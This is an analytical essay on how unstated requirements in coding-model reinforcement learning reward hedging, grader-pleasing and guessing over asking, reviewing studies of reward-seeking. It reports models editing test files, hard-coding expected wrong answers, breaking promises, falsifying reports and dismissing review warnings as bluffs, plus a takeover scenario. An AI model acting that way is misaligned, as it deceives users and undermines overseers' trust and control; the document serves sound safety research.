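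A pass/fail grader makes no such deduction, but an extra name might break another test, such as one that checks a module's list of public functions. If each extra name does this with probability *r*, the expected reward is 0.8(1 − *r*) for two names and 0.9(1 − *r*)² for three. Adding the second name raises the expected reward only if *r* is below 37.5%, and adding the third raises it further only if *r* is below about 11%.

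These figures assume that the code is correct. If it is correct with probability *c*, the second name adds only 0.3*c*. A deduction of 0.15 would deter a model that succeeds 40% of the time, because it gains 0.12 from the second name, but not one that succeeds 90% of the time and gains 0.27. The incentive to hedge grows with ability, as does the push toward a convention in the toy model.

GRPO's comparison within a group also favours the hedge. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, seven use only the most likely name, and one supplies the two most likely names. If the test requires the second name, only the hedged attempt passes, with an advantage of +2.65. If it requires the most likely name, all eight pass, and if it requires any other name, all eight fail. The model learns nothing in either of those cases. As long as the extra name isn't penalized, training in this example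 never discourages the hedge, and it strongly reinforces it on the 30% of tasks where the test requires the second name.

### Which graders allow it

A program can hedge between other conventions in the same way. If the task doesn't say where to save a file that the test reads, the program can save it in two places. If the test might identify a table column by name or by number, a function can accept both. Each alternative raises the expected reward by the probability that the test uses it, as long as the test ignores the others.

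Building more than the user asked for is also a hedge. It could often help, because about half of the flawed SWE-Gym tasks, including moto-5137, have tests that check something the issue didn't request. But there are many possible additions, so each is unlikely to be the one the tests check. An extra feature also takes more work than an extra name and is more likely to break something.

Hedging fails when the alternatives exclude each other. Django's date code has to return one value for an impossible year, so it can't return both `"0-0-0"` and the submitted numbers. (A model could return an object programmed to equal both strings, but that would be reward hacking.) Whether hedging works for the wording of an error message depends on how the test compares text. Pytest's usual check searches for the expected phrase anywhere in the message, so a long message with several phrasings might pass,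 but a test that compares the whole message would reject it.

Graders outside software testing vary in the same way. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward that only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the model's final answer, so a list of possible answers could pass. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, includes a check that runs the agent's program on random inputs and requires exactly the same output as a reference program, so printing two alternatives would fail. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) calls for a fixed number of answers, ignores any extras, and removes duplicates during training.

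A grader can also charge for extra answers. *A²Search* (2025) trains question-answering models with an F1 score, which is twice the number of matched reference answers divided by the answers given plus the reference answers. With one reference answer, a correct answer earns 1 on its own, 2/3 as one of two, and 1/2 as one of three. The table applies each kind of grader to the three probabilities above:

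| Grader | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for any match | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Deducts 0.15 per extra answer | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 20% risk per extra answer of failing another test | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| F1 score | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Accepts one exact output | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Even under the F1 score, giving two answers earns slightly more reward than giving one. *A²Search* also gives a reward of 0.1 for a well-formed answer that matches nothing, which reduces the difference to almost zero. Penalizing extra answers therefore weakens the incentive to hedge but doesn't always remove it.

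A limit on patch size would work like a deduction. So would a reviewer who reads the code, since the maintainers in METR's study objected to verbose patches. Hidden tests alone provide neither a size limit nor a code review.

### Lists and vague answers

The best evidence of hedging under a lenient grader comes from *MaskSearch* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching for information and compared three rewards. When the reward measured how much of the reference answer's text appeared in the response, the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant material. Adding a length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the paper notes that the model still listed candidate answers within the limit. A reward from a language-model judge beat the other two by 34.71 and 19.48 points. However, the evaluation also used a model as judge, which may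 favour that reward, and the paper doesn't report how often the model listed candidates.

A judge can also be too lenient. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), from the GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes pilot runs for models that answer questions about images. After more than 500 training iterations, the model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity problem with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models that served as judges accepted such answers. These two examples show that reward can teach a model to give answers vague enough to include the right one, but the paper doesn't report how common this was. The cause was careless judging, since nothing suggests that the questions lacked information.

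*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that a model trained to continue conversations sometimes put several possible lines in parentheses, which is closer to adding a second function name. This raised its score from a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This and the model's other tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge.

Unlike these studies, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) withheld information from the model on purpose in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, asked Qwen3-8B for several different answers, and rewarded it if one of them was right. After training, its list contained the right answer about 27% of the time. Its first answer was right 19% of the time, the same as a model trained to give a single answer, so the gain came from covering more possibilities.

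This is good evidence that a model can learn to use extra answers well when information is missing. It doesn't show that a model would offer them unasked, because the prompt requested a list and a separate reward encouraged distinct answers. Puri and colleagues also note that ordinary training with one answer per question pushes a model toward its most likely answer. A coding model might always choose the most likely name, or it might learn to include two names in the same Python file.

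In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) judged that 8.2% to 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers to difficult science problems came from shortcuts such as guessing and numerical search. But the models submitted only one answer per problem, so this isn't evidence of hedging.

### What audits of code can detect

If coding models hedged often, their patches should contain code that the tests don't need. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for such code in 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. They undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded, and 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the projects' own developers.

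This is weak evidence against widespread hedging. The comparison with developers reversed when Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch. More importantly, they treated neighbouring changed lines as one block. An alias directly below a new function would be part of the function's block, so the method would count the alias as needed.

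On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Hedging could explain this, but so could a general tendency to write more. Aliases should also matter less on DeepSWE, because its creators wrote the tests to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. Goel and colleagues studied finished models, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning changed the amount of unneeded code.

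Other audits have found code shaped to fit the tests, but that code usually does less than the task requires. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4% broke a requirement that the task stated or implied. In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked only the length of a compressed file, and a patch passed by cutting the end off a valid file, which left it unreadable. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu) describes agents that guess the likely tests and do just enough to pass them.

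Yao and colleagues searched for hard-coded answers, special treatment of tested inputs and tampering with the test system, but not for aliases. They also assumed that the official tests require only what the task asks for. Their audit therefore provides little evidence about tasks where hedging would help.

Experiments on weak judges suggest when training might discover a hedge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with language-model judges that sometimes accepted meaningless answers, such as a lone opening brace. For each such pattern, they multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which the model learned to exploit a pattern, the first one it exploited had the highest product. The model exploited patterns only on hard problems, where an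 accepted trick is often the only success in its group of sampled answers.

Graders should accept aliases fairly often on tasks with unstated names, so whether the model learns to write them depends largely on how often it does so before training. Nobody seems to have measured this. Lyu and colleagues found that the model produced their patterns too rarely for any to take hold within 300 steps, so they first fine-tuned it to produce them. Even then, each exploited pattern took hold only after earning at least 234 rewards.

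If a coding model added an alias in 1% of attempts, a SWE-Gym run of 10,240 attempts would contain about 100 attempts with an alias, too few to reach that number even if every one earned a reward. The two settings differ too much for a firm prediction, but a model could easily fail to learn a habit in a short academic run that it would learn in a much longer one.

### Hedging, backward compatibility and the cost to the user

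Giving a function a second name is often good practice. A project that renames a function may keep the old name for a few releases so that existing programs still work. A hedging alias instead adds a name that no program has ever used, in case a test calls it. A reviewer can usually tell the two apart by searching the project's earlier code and documentation for the name. A function that accepts several argument forms is harder to classify, because many Python libraries do this for convenience.

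A hedge leaves the user with more code to read and maintain. Once colleagues start using both names for a function, removing either one breaks somebody's program. Two copies of an output file can stop matching when a later change updates only one of them. Extra argument forms can also become a burden. In the pandas task, the project had to deprecate one of the two kinds of input that `read_json` accepted.

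Unneeded code is also hard to remove safely. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified changed how the program behaved, for example by suppressing an error. When they deleted every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests or the project's existing ones, they removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but about 11% of the patches then failed the hidden tests.

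Alternatives can help if the model presents them openly. Puri and colleagues also trained models to list possible diagnoses for a patient with a confidence for each, which a doctor could use to decide what to test for. A model that just adds a second function name to a patch hasn't told the user there was a choice to make.

### An experiment that would settle the cause

To find out whether unstated requirements cause aliasing, researchers could take coding tasks that need a new function and prepare three versions of each:

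| Version | Task text | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated name | Omits the name | Requires one name, drawn at random from several plausible ones |
| Stated name | Gives the name | Requires that name |
| Flexible test | Omits the name | Accepts any of the plausible names |

Researchers would train copies of one model on each version, with the same random seeds, and count the new aliases each copy writes on other tasks before and after training, excluding aliases that preserve an old name. Because the required name is drawn at random, the model can't learn a house style, so it could do better than its single best guess only by supplying several names.

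If aliases became more common only in the copy trained with unstated names, the missing requirement would be the likely cause. If they became more common in all three copies, the cause would be something the copies share, such as a general reward for longer patches. A small deduction for each extra name should then reduce aliasing by about as much as the expected-reward calculation predicts.

The researchers would also need to check how often the starting model writes aliases. If it almost never does, they could fine-tune it to write them at several rates, as Lyu and colleagues did, so that a negative result couldn't be explained by a lack of aliases to reinforce. Some of the new tasks should state the function's name, because a model that still adds a second name there has learned a habit that no longer depends on uncertainty.

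## Does the model learn to put the grader before the user?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do what it believes the grader rewards, even when it believes its user or developer wants something else. Researchers measured an increase in this tendency during the training of one OpenAI model. But no study has shown that unstated requirements cause it, and for most such requirements the model can earn the reward by guessing well, without acting against the user.

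### How the habit could form

A model can learn a house style or a habit of hedging without any concept of being graded. Reward-seeking requires that concept, because the model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

The argument that unstated requirements encourage reward-seeking starts with a group of attempts at one task, where a hidden test checks for something the task text doesn't mention. Attempts that include reasoning about what a test would probably check meet this requirement more often than the rest. The update makes the successful attempts more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. The next task has a different unstated requirement, but reasoning about the test helps again. Over many tasks, training rewards the general habit of guessing what the grader checks, although it doesn't consistently reward any particular guess.

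This assumes that reasoning about tests leads to more matches. In the pandas task, a model could produce the project's warning text from memory without considering any test. Training reinforces reasoning about the grader only if accepted attempts contain more of it than rejected ones. Developers with full training logs could check this by counting how often accepted and rejected attempts mention hidden tests.

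A hypothetical example shows how large the incentive might be. Two models each write a correct fix 80% of the time. One follows the request and matches an unstated convention in 30% of its attempts. The other also tries to guess the test and matches the convention in 50%. On tasks whose text contradicts the test, like the table-of-contents task in SWE-Bench Pro, only the guessing model ever earns the reward.

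| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Average reward, follows the request | Average reward, guesses the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests | 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unstated convention | 20% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Text contradicts the test | 5% | 0 | 0.24 |
| All tasks | 100% | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The guessing model earns 0.044 more reward on average, but this advantage would disappear if guessing lowered its success on sound tasks from 0.80 to 0.74.

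Only the contradictory tasks clearly teach a model to put the grader before the user, and they account for about a quarter of the advantage in this example. If the user didn't specify a function name, guessing the one in the test does them no harm. But some unstated requirements create a conflict, for example when the test checks for a feature the user never wanted or the model hedges by adding code the user doesn't need.

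### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra made a broader version of this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagined a company that trains a very capable model on many kinds of tasks, with people scoring its work. The model would come to understand its training well, including the mistakes its evaluators tend to make. Cotra says such a model "plays the training game" if it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its trainers and knowingly disregards their intent wherever that earns more reward.

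The argument compares this model with an honest, obedient one. If violating the trainers' intent never increased reward, the two would earn the same amount. If it does so in even a few situations, the model that watches for those situations earns more. More careful evaluators change which situations these are, but Cotra thought that removing all of them would take extraordinary caution or very clever training. Cotra was not convinced by arguments that honesty might be a simpler strategy to learn and that the model could therefore learn it despite a slightly lower reward.

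Cotra's story ends with AI systems seizing control from people, which depends on further assumptions that have little to do with hidden tests. Its comparison of rewards has the same structure as the example above, where the two models earn the same reward on sound tasks, so the flawed tasks determine which earns more. But the model in her story predicts its evaluators very well, so it loses little reward to wrong guesses. A weaker model might lose more by guessing than it gains.

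An experiment at Anthropic shows that training on many grader errors can produce a general habit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 errors that reward models (AI models that score answers during training) supposedly make. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and to Python code with names in `camelCase`, although Python programmers normally use `snake_case`.

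The researchers first trained a model on made-up articles describing these errors, but this barely changed how often its answers exploited them. They then trained it, by imitation and reinforcement learning, to exploit 47 of the 52 errors. Afterwards it also exploited the five they had held back and new ones described in a prompt.

So rewarding a model for exploiting specific quirks can teach it a general policy of pleasing the grader. However, Marks and colleagues deliberately built this model to do so, and they gave it a description of the errors before it earned any reward for exploiting them. A coding model that fails a hidden test receives no such description, so it would have to discover on its own that the graders have quirks.

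### Measuring whose wishes a model follows

An obedient model and a reward-seeking one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the user asked for. To tell them apart, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether the model then behaved differently (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

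The team generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents, which is roughly how it learned facts about the real world. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how an AI model responds, because the model might otherwise just imitate the behaviour it read about.

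Putting the claim in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test because the claims were false and often silly. In one of the team's examples, a model chose the user's preferred style because it reasoned that graders would reward siding with users.

Early trials also showed that changing only a model's beliefs about the grader isn't enough to tell whether it is trying to please the grader. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and starts writing them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users must like them too. The team saw a similar inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read that EU law favoured comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

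The final design therefore sets the grader against an opposing authority, which is the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. In one copy of the model, the documents have the grader rewarding a feature *f* and the other authority preferring its opposite. In a second copy, they have the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

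```
grader gap = rate of f (grader rewards f, other authority prefers not-f)
           − rate of f (grader rewards not-f, other authority prefers f)
```

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The gap is 70 points toward the grader's preference. If the model followed the user's preference instead, the first copy would write fewer comprehensions than the second and the gap would be negative. If the model ignored both, the gap would be near zero.

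Højmark and colleagues measure the gap in log-odds for their main comparisons, because raw differences understate changes near 0% and 100%. Rises from 90% to 99% and from 50% to 59% are both 9 points, but the first is 2.4 in log-odds and the second is 0.4.

The team tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that version and notes that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way. The documents about the grader may also have been more convincing than the others. That would distort the size of a single gap but not a change between two models that had read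 the same documents, so such changes are more reliable than the size of any one gap.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from different points in a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model for capabilities and came before any safety training. They tested three style choices that don't affect whether code works: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail.

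From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the gap averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks widened for all three pairings that included the grader. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, those pairings should have shifted too.

The increase was clear on the short Python problems but smaller and partly uncertain on Agentic Coding, a set of programming exercises that the model solves with tools. Of the 14 sets, Agentic Coding is probably the most like the tasks in SWE-Gym. The team doesn't know why the trend is weaker there, but models may recall the planted facts less often in more complex settings.

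Quotation marks matter little to anyone, so the team repeated the comparison with honesty. In one set of tasks, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needs to finish the job. The documents had the grader rewarding completed tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanding honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

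| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it was fine-tuned on any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty barely changed how often it did so, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from doing so. The early checkpoint broke the promise less often than before under both conditions, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model can falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two conditions was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

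This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew in that run. But it comes from one run of one model family, and the team had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning extensively before the method worked reliably.

The method also detected a change in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks with unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which agrees with Redwood's impression that this model had internalised its training less.

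The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught more than a single trick. But it did so by accepting wrong solutions, whereas unstated conventions cause graders to reject correct ones.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model may have learned to skip difficult tests without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may do honest work because it believes the grader rewards that.

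### Reasoning about grading

Models sometimes write out their reasoning about grading. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, studies such reasoning in the same o3 run. Metagaming is its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is given, as when a board game player uses knowledge that their character would not have.

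This reasoning became more common during training, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. On an impossible coding task, for example, the late checkpoint reasoned about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its work. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. In at least one environment, the share of attempts with such reasoning rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change.

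On the impossible coding task, later alignment training reduced the share of attempts containing reasoning about oversight only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the report-falsification scenario, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing those thoughts down.

Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model does, which is one reason the grader gap relies on behaviour. Højmark and colleagues looked at two o3 checkpoints on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. They found reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32% of the transcripts, but 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at it. In one transcript, the model added an unrelated piece of text-processing code because a grading file in its workspace checked for that pattern. This is close to meeting an unstated requirement, except that the model could read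 the grader. The team chose that transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A simple experiment tests whether a model follows the user's instruction or the grader's reward. The user asks for a random odd number while a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, or the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a late o3 checkpoint was asked for an odd number and answered 4.

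*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports many variations on this setup. The late checkpoint followed the reward hint more often than the early one or the released o3, and the difference remained when the researchers renamed the reward field or reworded the instructions. The late checkpoint also decoded hints written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to reason in. The researchers then told it that this was a test of reward hacking, that following the hint would be misaligned, and that they did not want it to do so. It still sometimes followed the hint. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

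The lower rate in the released o3 suggests that safety training reduced or hid this behaviour, so results from the intermediate checkpoints overstate how often users would have encountered it. The experiment also tells the model what the grader prefers, which a hidden test does not. It therefore shows whether the model favours the grader or the user when given that information, but not whether it would try to infer the grader's preference when a task doesn't state it.

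### When the tests contradict the task

Coding agents face a similar choice when they can see a test that is wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. They told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by breaking that instruction.

Leading models of 2025 often put the grader before the user on tasks set in large projects, and much less often on short, self-contained problems. Some edited the tests after being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the wrong answer that the test expected.

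On one set of short problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't say what to do about faulty tests. When the prompt told them to stop and report such tests, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. This is evidence against a fixed preference for the grader, at least in GPT-5, although a reward-seeking model might also obey the stricter prompt because it takes the prompt as a sign that the grader now rewards honesty.

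When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the agents almost never passed. The tests are also hidden during training on tasks like those in SWE-Gym, so a model seldom sees a contradiction it could exploit. *ImpossibleBench* most resembles a case where the task description is misleading and the model makes a very good guess about the test.

### Stopping at an imagined check

A model can also try to satisfy a grader that it only imagines. Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents, describes agents that reason about which tests the evaluation will probably run, write a few easy tests, and declare the task finished as soon as these pass. The agents ignore unusual inputs and never meet the real requirement. In office work, agents similarly estimate a user's rough expectations and hand over something that barely meets them.

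Fu doesn't count this as reward hacking because the agent doesn't tamper with the tests or exploit a loophole. According to Fu, the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, but better training examples or simply forcing the agent to keep working reduce it considerably.

This is one practitioner's account and gives no rates. Reward-seeking could explain the behavior, but an agent may instead have learned to stop at the first sign of success without considering a grader.

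Unstated requirements are also an unlikely source of this habit, because tests like the one for moto-5137 penalize an agent for doing only what the issue asks. Tests that check too little are the more plausible cause, since they reward unfinished work.

### Could unstated requirements be the cause?

None of the measurements above compares training with and without unstated requirements. OpenAI has not published how many of o3's training tasks had unstated requirements, so the growth of reward-seeking in that run can't be attributed to them.

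Højmark and colleagues suspect a more general cause, that paying attention to the grader helps under almost any reward. Even with perfect tests, a model that reasons about what a test would check may remember to handle an empty list or a negative number. Reward-seeking could therefore grow on sound tasks, and unstated requirements would add to it.

Exploitable tests are another possible cause, since Redwood's models learned from them. They seem less likely to explain the o3 trend, because OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking in that run's training environments, though some hacks may have gone unnoticed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming, or scoring well in ways the designers did not intend, by 32% to 170%. This increase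 is consistent with all of these causes.

The AI company Prime Intellect has run the experiments that come closest to varying an unstated requirement. Its model writes text under visible rules, such as a limit on words per sentence, and gets a bonus for including a hidden word that the prompt never mentions. If the developers set the bonus high enough, the model earns more reward by inserting the word even where this spoils the visible task. But a model could learn to insert the word because doing so was rewarded, without representing a grader, so this design tests how a model acquires one quirk, not whether it becomes reward-seeking.

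A more direct test would measure the grader gap in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on original and audited SWE-Gym tasks. The opposing documents would have to concern a choice that neither set of tests checks, such as which quotation marks to use, because otherwise the measurement would pick up conventions the models learned in training. The runs may also have been too short to change such a general tendency.

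### Telling the model that the rewarded behaviour is intended

Apollo's researchers hypothesize that each time a model notices a conflict between what earns reward and what its developers intended, and picks what earns reward, training strengthens its tendency to choose reward over intent. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore treat a sudden rise in the grader gap during training as a warning that a grader is rewarding something it shouldn't.

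If the hypothesis is right, it matters whether the model notices a conflict. A model that names a function `get_annotation` has no reason to think it is going against anyone's wishes. But if it is told to use one space and uses two because it thinks a test probably requires two, it has chosen the grader over the instruction. By this reasoning, misleading descriptions should encourage reward-seeking much more than missing names do, even though they are rarer.

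Apollo's researchers propose a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that they intend the rewarded behaviour, even if it doesn't look that way. The model then never earns a reward for knowingly disregarding their intent. The developers remove the instruction after training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the idea with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. A small Qwen model learned from coding examples that were all reward hacks, with an added instruction to care only about passing the given tests. Two of the four versions of this instruction left the model better at writing correct solutions than before training. Instructions unrelated to reward hacking worked much worse.

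*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried this with reinforcement learning, on arithmetic puzzles whose test file the model could alter. Two Qwen models exploited the loophole in nearly every attempt when the extra instruction was present, and almost never without it. The instruction largely limited the cheating to prompts that contained it, but it didn't improve the training signal, since the models still earned their rewards by cheating.

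Apollo's researchers expect this to slow the growth of reward-seeking but not to stop it. A model that predicts its grader correctly always earns a high reward, so training can't penalise the prediction itself. They also warn that the instruction could backfire by drawing the model's attention to a conflict it hadn't noticed. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculated models still generalised badly.

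A developer might add a line to each training task saying that hidden tests may require details the description leaves out, and that matching them is part of the job. Guessing `"0-0-0"` in the Django task would then count as following instructions. But a model that had just been fixing the bug would then have a reason to think about the grader on every task, including those with no unstated requirements.

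## Can unstated requirements teach anything useful?

Unstated requirements can teach something useful if the model can find out what is missing. If the project's files reveal the requirement, the reward favours reading them. Otherwise it favours guessing, which helps a later user only if that user happens to want the same thing. A person could often find out by asking, but pass/fail grading discourages questions when nobody is there to answer them.

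### The case for leaving things out

People who ask for work leave most of what they want unsaid. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares a complete request to the map in a Borges story that had to grow as large as the empire it showed.

Paying customers also leave out requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 100 software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The clients' opening requests lacked details that the finished software needed, and the clients supplied them in conversation.

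A model trained only on tasks that specify every name and return value might learn to follow the text and never open a neighbouring file. Strict tests also have an advantage over loose ones. If every function in a module raises an exception on bad input, a test that requires an exception will reject a new function that silently returns nothing. A looser test would accept it, and the model would get no signal that it had ignored the project's convention.

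### Could the model have found out?

This argument works for inferable requirements. Suppose the hidden test in the Django date task had required the existing fallback, the submitted numbers joined by hyphens, for an absurdly large year. The issue wouldn't mention the value, but a model that read the existing handler would pass, and a model that invented its own value would fail. Over many such tasks, the reward would favour reading the handler first. (The real test, which requires `"0-0-0"`, does the opposite.)

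*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite kind. A task asks for "appropriate" handling of the epoch in version strings. The epoch is a prefix, such as the `1` in `1:2.4`, that overrides normal version ordering. A program could remove it, convert it to a standard form, or leave it to other code. If a hidden test accepted only removal, training would push the model toward removing epochs. That would suit some users, but others would get software that sorts their versions wrongly.

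A learned guess is more useful when more users share the convention. Trinh and colleagues did not count details such as three retries or port 8080 as missing information, because an experienced developer would guess them. A model that learned such defaults from reward would serve most users well, but it would probably have learned them already from public code in pretraining.

Sometimes the user has no preference, as with the name of Pylint's `get_annotation`, so even a correct guess doesn't help them.

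Developers can state some requirements and leave others for the model to infer. In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues gave their two AI systems a list of every identifier that appeared in the tests or the reference fix but not in the issue, and noted whether each one existed elsewhere in the project. When they repaired a task, they added only requirements that a flagged assertion enforced, so the model still had to find the project's naming conventions. Only 42 of the 512 tasks in their audited training set had any added text. The argument for leaving requirements unstated is therefore a good objection to exhaustive task descriptions but a weak one to this kind of repair. The argument is also plausible but largely untested, since none of these studies measured whether training on inferable requirements makes a model read more of the code.

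### Why pass/fail grading discourages questions

A programmer who didn't know how to handle epochs would ask someone. OpenAI points out that GitHub issues were written for people who could discuss them at length. A training task usually gives the model the opening message but no one to discuss it with.

Suppose a model stops to ask which treatment the user wants. Nobody replies, the code stays unchanged, and the tests fail, so the reward is 0. If the model guesses instead and has probability *q* of passing, its average reward is *q*. Guessing therefore has a higher average reward whenever *q* is above zero, even at 1%.

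The logit calculation from the toy model shows how quickly asking disappears. If the model asks in a share *a* of its attempts and guesses in the rest, then:

```
expected reward    = (1 − a) × q
push toward asking = −q × a(1 − a)
```

In a GRPO group, an attempt that ends in a question has a negative advantage if any other attempt passes and an advantage of zero if all fail. Training therefore never reinforces asking, and it discourages asking most where guesses often succeed.

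A model could also submit its best guess and mention the open question in its final message. The tests check only the code, so this also earns *q*, and training neither encourages nor discourages mentioning the question.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about graders in general. If a grader awards only 1 or 0 and always gives 0 to "I don't know", abstaining is never the model's best response, whatever it believes about the right answer, because some answer has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench.

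Their analysis mostly concerns facts, such as a person's birthday. It leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the model can't see, such as a question about phones from a user who means landlines. Unstated requirements fall into this second group, but the incentive to guess still applies because it exists whenever guessing sometimes passes and asking for clarification never does.

### When a question is worth its cost

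Outside training, a wrong guess costs the user something. M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the best expected outcome after hearing the answer, minus the best expected outcome without it. As an illustration, let a correct result be worth 1 to the user, let a wrong guess cost *w* (the time spent finding and undoing it), and let a question cost *k* (the interruption). If the user knows the answer and the model then does the work correctly:

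```
value of guessing = q − (1 − q) × w
value of asking   = 1 − k

asking is better when q < 1 − k / (1 + w)
```

The table shows how sure of its guess a model should be before it goes ahead without asking:

| Cost of the question (*k*) | Wrong guess costs 0 | Wrong guess costs 1 | Wrong guess costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |

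Even when a wrong guess does no harm, asking a quick question is better than making a guess that is right 80% of the time. A pass/fail grader makes guessing the better choice because it gives no credit for asking. This amounts to setting *k* to 1 and *w* to 0, which lowers the threshold to zero.

Kalai and colleagues suggest changing *w*. Each benchmark question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points and "I don't know" scores 0. (With *k* at 1 and *w* at 9, the formula above gives the same 90%.) They would like established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt this. In training, though, the penalty would also apply to correct patches that fail a flawed test, so a model might learn to turn down work it could do well.

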